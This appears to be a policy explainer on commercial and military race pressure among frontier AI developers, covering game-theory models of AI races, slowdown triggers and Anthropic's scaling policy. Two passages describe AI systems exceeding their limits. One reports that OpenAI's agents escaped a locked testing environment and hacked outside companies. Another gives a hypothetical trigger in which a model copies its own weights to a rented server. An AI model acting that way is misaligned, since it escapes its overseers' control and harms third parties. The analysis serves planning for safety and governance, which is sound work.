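# Planning for military and commercial race pressure on AI projects that may need to slow or halt

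## What race pressure is and what it means to slow an AI project

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, and a larger group of Chinese companies is some months behind. Any of these developers may one day have reason to slow down. For example, its staff may find that a new model deceives its testers, or that their security would not stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the model. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or take less care because a rival may reach the same goal first.

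A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI development or release, from a short delay to a full halt. Developers build and use models in stages, and can slow one stage while the others continue.

### The stages of a model, and which of them can slow

A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and has it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. Pretraining occupies a data centre full of specialised chips for weeks or months.

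After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Further training, called post-training, makes it useful. Engineers train the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems, and people or other models grade its replies. This stage shapes much of the model's behaviour.

The developer's staff then use the model in their own work, usually before its public release. This stage once mattered little but is now very important. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems.

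The last stage of an AI project is release. Most American developers sell access to their models over the internet and can switch that access off. A developer can also release an "open-weight" model by publishing its weights, which nobody can then recall.

A developer could postpone pretraining while its researchers keep developing better methods. It could finish a model and keep its own researchers from using it for a while, or use it freely in-house and withhold it from customers. These choices have very different effects, and the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it slows progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model built at the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued delayed dangerous capabilities by a median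 of two to three days. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research delayed the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The comparison is slightly unfair because the postponement happens once and the wait recurs with every model, and Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low.

Withholding a release protects the public from misuse of that model and reduces the developer's sales, but it doesn't slow the developer's research.

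### Slowdown, halt and pacing

A halt is a slowdown in which a named activity, such as training or release, stops completely for a time. Journalists and developers often call this a pause. OpenAI, for example, paused its model training after its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The company revealed the incident in July 2026, and Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause.

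Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, popularized the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that the technology can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

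Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. Lifland would have development resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Slowing down might provide an extra year, but getting ten would require a way to stop everyone.

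### Where the pressure comes from

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. A developer gains by racing if its rival slows, and is left behind if it slows while its rival races. Both therefore race, which leaves them less safe and worse off than if both had slowed.

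A developer can reason this way without being greedy. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader called RogerDearnaley considered a company that cares only about the outcome. If the company thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going right if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely, because the rival carries on. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the company's belief that it is the careful one. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, they will all race and think they are right to.

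Commercial pressure comes from revenue, investors, customers and talent. A rival's product threatens a developer's revenue once it is good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If such models stay close to the best ones at a fraction of the price, the leaders' profit margins collapse. The obvious defence is to stay ahead, and a slowdown gives up some of that lead. Customers do switch, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses were already using Chinese models widely because they were cheap, easy to adapt and performed near the frontier.

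Investors have a great deal at stake, as Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market now depends on the story of AI growth. They do not always punish caution, though. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced new pacing measures, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. This is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a long halt, because the rise was measured over one morning and followed a short delay that left research running.

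Competition for talent can push companies to race or to adopt responsible practices. Researchers like to work on the best models, which favours the leading company. But Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, after which those companies tended to take an interest in the same practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more critical, concluding that Anthropic induces others to race on both safety and capability. The safety gains don't justify the faster capability race if, as Mowshowitz thinks, the standard of safety at the "top" is still far too low.

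Military pressure comes from fear of a rival state and from defence customers. This fear can arise without a war or a weapon. The House Homeland Security Committee likened Chinese AI models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which then cost billions of dollars to remove. The committee's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. In this climate, a developer that proposes a halt is offering to stop supplying what the legislators want more of. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed the petition, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

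Defence customers add more direct pressure. Armed forces that have built a company's models into their planning want those models kept running and improved, and their government has more power over the company than a customer who can only cancel a subscription.

Commercial competition and fear of China are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. If all the American companies slowed together, none would lose customers to another, but the fear of China would remain and might well grow.

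### Who is competing, and how far apart they are

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier AI companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Prominent Chinese companies include Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and MiniMax. An agreement among the American companies might need only a few signatures, but no single Chinese company could speak for the others.

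A planner most wants to know the lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the project's current capability. In a November 2026 passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Amodei estimated that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An outside check on this estimate is useful because Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, and small gaps make that sacrifice look larger.

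Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. By that measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. For the first part of 2026, the group estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are largely Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months. These figures suggest that Amodei's range is about right, though perhaps it slightly overstates the American lead.

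The gap also depends on the skill. Barry found the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July the British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3's hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A developer worried about cyberattacks may have more room to slow down than the general index suggests.

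The gap also changes over time. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts it at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025, using approximate values read from Epoch's chart. A plan that assumes a fixed lead could be badly wrong within a year.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, leaving out whatever the companies keep to themselves, and cover a period when nobody slowed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a planner should ask what the gap would be if American companies did slow down. Part of China's capability is homegrown, and part comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to SCSP, Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million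 exchanges with Claude to four Chinese firms, a figure that rests on Anthropic's own account. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, it would slow when American progress did, and the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than it might seem. Nobody knows how heavily it depends on distillation, and SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot be used to separate copied gains from original ones.

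Even so, by Amodei's own numbers, a developer cannot gain an extra year just by giving up its own lead. In his September essay, he hoped for an extra year or two. In November, he estimated that the Americans are usually 6 to 12 months ahead of China, and that any one company is only a few months ahead of its closest competitors. The extra time has to come from agreements with rivals or from measures that hold them back.

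### How the idea developed

The idea that an AI project should use its lead over competitors to work on safety predates the dominance of today's AI companies. In November 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed what an adequate project to build artificial general intelligence would need. MIRI published the list in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). It included trustworthy command, secrecy, security, and enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious competitors. Yudkowsky expected that the leading project would be able to build a system that could destroy the world at least a year before it could build one safely. Without a lead, the project would have to rush through that period. No company today comes close to meeting this standard.

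In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands signed it, but the leading companies did not agree to a pause. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This is a fair objection to pausing for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. It is a weaker objection to pausing for time to write laws or negotiate, because neither requires experiments on advanced models.

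In 2026 the request came from inside the industry. Axios reported that in June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. That is only just compatible with Amodei's later rejection of a pause, since a developer can want the ability to pause without wanting to use it. After the July break-in Altman, long a proponent of acceleration, told reporters about discussions with White House officials on the need to pace development, and said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. In a September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the OpenAI incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater capabilities. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators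 within each company, coordination among democracies, and then worldwide coordination. The Associated Press reported in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) that the United States and China were still racing that month, even as they voiced concerns.

### Why a project has to prepare

Suppose a developer first discusses a halt in the week when it needs one. By then it has leased data centres for years ahead and must pay the rent even if it stops training. It has promised customers a service and told shareholders to expect growth, and a defence ministry may be relying on its models. Each of these commitments was sensible when the company made it. The people who want to stop must persuade their colleagues to break several of them at once, on evidence that is probably incomplete, while a rival a few months behind keeps working.

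Much of this is easier to arrange early. A customer may accept a clause permitting safety delays when signing a contract, but will demand much more in exchange once a delay has begun. It is also easier to decide early who has the authority to stop a training run and what evidence should be enough to stop it.

Because the leads are small, improvising does even more harm. If a company with a three-month lead stops work while its executives argue for five weeks, it loses more than a third of that lead, but if it keeps working, it goes on building the system that alarmed them.

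## Estimating how far rivalry will cut into caution

A project with a small lead could lose it by slowing down, but how much caution it will give up to stay ahead may also depend on how much it minds losing and how long its safety work takes. Economists and game theorists have built models of the AI race that combine these factors. The models can't forecast what a particular company will do, but they help a planner see which facts matter and spot plans that rest on unstated assumptions.

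### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model that all the later work described here cites. Each team has a capability, a number measuring how good it is at building AI, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40 per cent chance of success and a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

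Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without giving its rival a reason to overtake. Call the leader's safety level s. The rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − lead, and it would then succeed with about that probability. If it concedes, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − enmity) × s to the rival. The rival therefore holds back as long as

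s − lead ≤ (1 − enmity) × s,

which simplifies to s ≤ lead ÷ enmity. The leader's safety is lead ÷ enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60 per cent. The rival could overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it concedes, the leader has a 40 per cent chance of a success worth 0.5 to the rival. Both options have an expected value of 0.2, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking.

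A lead of 1 is the amount of progress a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions would delay a project by twelve months and it is three months ahead, its lead is 0.25. A three-month lead is therefore comfortable if the safety work takes two months, but nearly useless if it takes three years.

The model gives every team the same enmity, but the calculation uses only the rival's, because the rival decides whether to overtake. A leader that wants time should therefore consider how badly the rival would take losing, and might gain time by making defeat more bearable.

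The same reasoning applies to several rivals. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of an American competitor and nine months ahead of a Chinese one, and its precautions would take twelve months. If, for illustration, the American competitor's enmity is 0.5 and the Chinese one's is 1, the American competitor limits the leader's safety to 0.5 and the Chinese one limits it to 0.75. An agreement between the two American companies would therefore raise the limit only to 0.75.

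The formula is probably too pessimistic for very small leads. If two teams are exactly level, the lead is 0 and the formula gives a safety level of 0, however mild their enmity. This happens because the formula assumes that the highest score always wins. A team can then take the whole prize by being slightly less careful than its equal, and its equal can respond the same way until neither takes any precautions. In a real race luck also plays a part, so a tiny cut in safety only slightly improves a team's odds of winning.

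### Knowing more about rivals, and having more of them

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled teams that know less. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, none can tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race, so the temptation to cut is weaker. With two teams, the formulas give a one in two chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, and two in three when both teams know both capabilities. These figures assume an enmity of 1 and capabilities that vary over a range as wide as the gain from dropping all precautions.

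In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how hostile they are to each other and how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, because somebody is then more likely to be close behind the leader. With five teams in the same example, the chance is 80 per cent under total ignorance and 83 per cent under full information. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

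The model does not show that developers should hide their progress. Its teams choose their level of safety once and never respond to one another. They also make no promises, so the model leaves out the use of information to check whether a rival is keeping one.

### Races that last many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets the developers respond to each other. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Each round brings a little income, and finishing first brings a large prize. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy whatever their opponent did last. The simulation has 100 developers, who tend to imitate whoever is doing well.

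If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize sooner and earn 1.5 times as much per round as they would if all were safe, provided no setback occurs. Once the risk of a setback exceeds one third (1 − 1/1.5), the group would do better if everyone were safe. But developers who imitate one another move towards safety only when the risk exceeds 78 per cent (1 − 1/4.5), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the entire prize. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they copy unsafe behaviour and all end up worse off. This range is wider when there are more developers.

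In a long race, steady income matters more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour tends to win by itself. Han and colleagues then reverse their advice and say that where the risk is low, regulators should encourage risk-taking, because caution holds back useful products. This advice deserves suspicion for advanced AI, because the welfare they maximise is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to everybody else.

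### When everyone shares the disaster

In the basic version of that model, a reckless developer hurts only itself. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster makes no difference to how much care developers take, even if it would destroy all of them.

Two players can each deploy an advanced AI at some cost. If the AI turns out safe, the player that deployed it takes the prize; otherwise, a catastrophe harms both players equally. Each player compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so a player deploys whenever its expected prize exceeds the cost of deployment.

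Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and each player loses 10 in a catastrophe. With a rival, a player is better off deploying first if the prize is worth more than 2. A player without a rival would wait until the prize was worth 12, when the expected prize of 6 would cover the deployment cost of 1 and the expected catastrophe loss of 5. For any prize between 2 and 12, both players rush to deploy a system on which each expects to lose. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the top of the range rises to 102 and the bottom stays at 2.

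Rivalry cuts further into caution when each player thinks it is the careful one, and the developer most worried about catastrophe may then have the strongest reason to hurry. The company in the previous section, for example, gave itself an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome and its rival 60 per cent. If a catastrophe is a loss of 10, that company believes that deploying first prevents an expected loss of 2. This is more than the cost of deployment, so the company would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

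The catastrophe cancels out in Tan's comparison because a player that waits leaves the decision to a rival that deploys anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. The players can't both wait. Tan argues that the race is already under way, so a player should take its rival's acceleration as given. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers decide beforehand whether to cooperate, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed the first mover's gain. If a project can influence whether its rival goes ahead, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

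Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents was a small test of that prediction. OpenAI paused its training in response, but the race continued, and nobody knows what a worse incident would do.

### When pacing can last

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes the option that Tan leaves out by letting two firms choose their speed from moment to moment, anywhere between a standstill and full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm does. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

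Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on how large the risk is compared with the profit from going faster. If the risk is low, firms race and pacing cannot last. If it is high, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows, so it is no longer stable for every firm to race. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

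One of the paper's examples lies in this middle range. Two level firms are each worth 0.40 per unit of their starting rate of profit if both pace forever, and 0.345 if both race. Both would prefer to pace together, since that makes them worth about 16 per cent more. But if a firm with a small lead slows down alone, lets its rival catch up, and then races again, it is worth 0.340, about 1.5 per cent less than if it had never slowed.

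In this model, the danger affects behaviour because a leader that slows down makes everyone safer, at least until its rival catches up. A follower can't do this by slowing down, because the risk depends on the leader's capability. Tan's bleak reasoning therefore fits a follower better than a leader.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm can see the other's progress, then add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, a firm that breaks its word and races throughout a six-month delay gains three months' extra progress, which is about the gap between the leading American companies. Pacing survives any delay if the risk is high enough, and fails whatever the delay if the risk is low. In the middle range of risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that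 a firm could in effect shorten the delay by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside inspector with continuing, employee-like access.

This result differs from the finding that ignorance is safest because teams in the two models can respond differently to what they learn. In the 2013 model, a team that discovers a close rival can only cut its precautions. In this model, a firm that sees its rival pacing can safely keep pacing, and knows that cheating would soon restart the race. Transparency probably helps most once rivals have an understanding to enforce. Tan adds that reliable monitoring calms both sides while they are far from deployment, but may set off a sprint when the laggard sees that the leader is close to deploying.

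### How much of the hurry comes from competition

Planners also want to know what developers would do without competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower usually reduces the total hazard because safety knowledge has more time to build up. Gan calculates how large that reduction must be before a company will accept one more month of delay.

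| Reason to hurry | What it adds to the reduction a company demands |
|---|---|
| Discounting: profit now is worth more than profit later | 0.25% |
| Shared hazard: a company counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds | 0.50% |
| Contest: arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market | 7.5% |
| Total | about 8.3% |

A speed rule binding all three companies would leave only the discounting. They would take 69 months instead of 18 to get through the period, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to 6 per cent.

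These figures describe a scenario and are not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to reproduce that share. The 7.5 per cent accounts for the part of an assumed speed that discounting and shared hazard do not explain. The contest explains 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing and the shared hazard explains the rest, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove them. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent.

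Gan's comparisons between remedies are more useful than the exact figures. If one company alone slows to the coordinated pace, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Raising every company's safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power works slightly better, lowering the chance to 54 per cent, but the companies undo part of the gain by racing harder. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge of September 2026 that does not limit speed.

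Another result is that openness could slow a race rather than speed it up. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals also read what they publish.

### What people do in an experimental race

All these models assume that players calculate or imitate in a tidy way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had real people play a race game. They recruited participants online, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, with each person representing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five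 rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know in advance which round would be the last.

Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tied pair split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, and for a winner who had chosen it every time it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

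Two players who always chose Safe would average 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. But a player who chooses Unsafe once in an otherwise safe nine-round race wins the whole prize, at a risk of 10 per cent even in the most dangerous group. The 2013 model has the same temptation to be slightly less careful than one's rival.

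From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's general willingness to take risks would influence their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

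The clearest other pattern was that participants responded to their opponent's last choice. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, those whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to increase a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without adjustment for first-round choices (p = 0.11). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe against an opponent who chose Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

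The experiment had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. The stakes were also only a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. With those reservations, a planner should worry at least as much about seeing a rival cut corners as about falling behind.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The AI race is usually compared to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would most like to race while its rival stops, and stopping together is only second best. In a stag hunt, stopping together is each side's first choice. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone, so a hunter goes for the stag only if he trusts the others.

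The numbers below are invented, and higher is better for side A.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| A races, B stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A stops, B races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains 1 by racing whether or not B stops, so even certainty that B will stop gives A no reason to stop. In the stag hunt, A should stop if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to stop. Preparing to stop alone lowers that threshold, which makes a joint halt easier to start. If preparation raises the value to A of stopping alone from 1 to 1.5, A needs only 33 per cent confidence that B will stop.

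A planner needs different tools for the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, through measures such as legal penalties, liability, or a windfall clause that shares the winner's profits. Inspections alone would only reveal that the rival is cheating. In a stag hunt, both sides already want the same outcome and mainly need assurance that the other will cooperate. A conditional commitment (a promise to stop if named rivals do) is credible here because neither side gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

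Repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. A developer that would gain from cheating once may still keep its word if its rival would notice and go back to racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, each firm prefers joint pacing to the race that its own cheating would start, so the game works like a stag hunt.

It is hard to tell whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's call for pacing. We would expect that in a stag hunt, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down and might say the same. A project can at least ask its own leaders, in private, whether they would stop if they were certain their rivals had stopped. If they would not, their own preferences are those of a prisoner's dilemma, and better inspection of rivals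 won't make them stop.

### What a planner can measure

| Quantity | How well a planner can know it |
|---|---|
| Time that full precautions would take | Fairly well for its own project, from past schedules |
| Number of serious rivals | Well |
| Lead over each rival | Roughly, from benchmarks that miss unreleased models |
| Delay before a rival's progress becomes visible | Poorly without inspectors |
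| Value of arriving first | Partly, from how customers move after a rival's release |
| How much a rival minds losing | By judgement only |
| Chance and cost of catastrophe | By judgement only |

The time that precautions take is the most neglected of these quantities. A project can estimate it without anyone else's cooperation, and needs the estimate to judge whether its lead is long enough to take those precautions. The estimate will still be uncertain for kinds of safety work that nobody has yet completed.

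The chance of catastrophe is the most troublesome quantity to estimate. Tan concedes that neither this chance nor the cost is observable in practice. Gan cites estimates ranging from medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers to 75 per cent for a rapid takeoff with almost no safety effort, though they don't all describe the same event. Yet this chance largely determines whether pacing is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and whether stopping together is a developer's first choice.

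Two developers with the same lead and finances may therefore believe they are playing different games. A developer that thinks the danger is slight will see a prisoner's dilemma, while one that thinks it is grave will see a stag hunt. An agreement between them could fail even with perfect inspection, because the less worried developer would still rather race. Sharing credible evidence of danger with rivals may do more to make a joint halt possible than gaining another month of lead.

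## Setting the conditions that trigger a slowdown

If a developer's leaders disagree about how dangerous their work is, they will struggle to agree on stopping while a rival is close behind. They can settle part of the argument early by choosing a trigger, a written condition that should start a slowdown once it is met.

### What can serve as a trigger

Some triggers depend on what a model can do. A developer might decide to stop if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Other triggers depend on an incident, such as an AI agent escaping from its testing environment. The rate of progress can also be a trigger, since much faster progress leaves less time to test each model. A developer can also stop because a safeguard is missing, for example if its security would not keep out the people who will try to steal its next model.

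These triggers give different amounts of warning. An incident is the easiest to recognise, but by then something has already gone wrong. A change in the rate of progress shows up only after several models. A good capability test can give warning before any harm occurs. A missing safeguard can give the earliest warning, because a developer can compare its security plans with its training schedule months ahead.

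Any trigger needs a measurement, a person who must declare the result, and a specific action that follows. "We will take appropriate measures if our models become dangerous" has none of these. As a hypothetical example, a usable trigger might depend on whether outside testers find that a model can copy its own weights to a rented server. If it succeeds in more than one of 20 attempts, the head of security informs the board within 48 hours, and staff stop using the model for research the same day.

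Measurement has been the hardest part in practice. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. The company then supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

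A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached a danger threshold can reverse the burden of proof. From October 2024, Anthropic required its staff to make the case that a model was well short of each threshold. When it could not be sure, it applied the stricter safeguards.

A trigger also has to fire early enough to leave time to respond. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with a sixfold margin, so that they would give warning well before a model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not aimed for that margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods. It dropped the figure from the next version of the policy.

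### The pause in Anthropic's first policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that links dangerous capabilities to required precautions. The first version grouped the precautions into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

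In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, describes one of their original goals as a "forcing function". A company that can't train its next model until its security improves has a strong reason to improve it quickly. On this view, the pause was largely meant to motivate that work, and the company hoped never to have to pause.

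People still disagree about whether such policies promised a pause regardless of what rivals did. The evaluation group METR, which worked with Karnofsky on the idea, had described developers delaying "if needed" until safeguards were ready. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader conceded that this wording did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to read it as making an exception if rivals kept going.

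Version 1 of Anthropic's own policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Version 2, in October 2024, extended this exception to ordinary competitors. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

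The promise itself remained in place for another sixteen months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 replaced it on 24 February 2026.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

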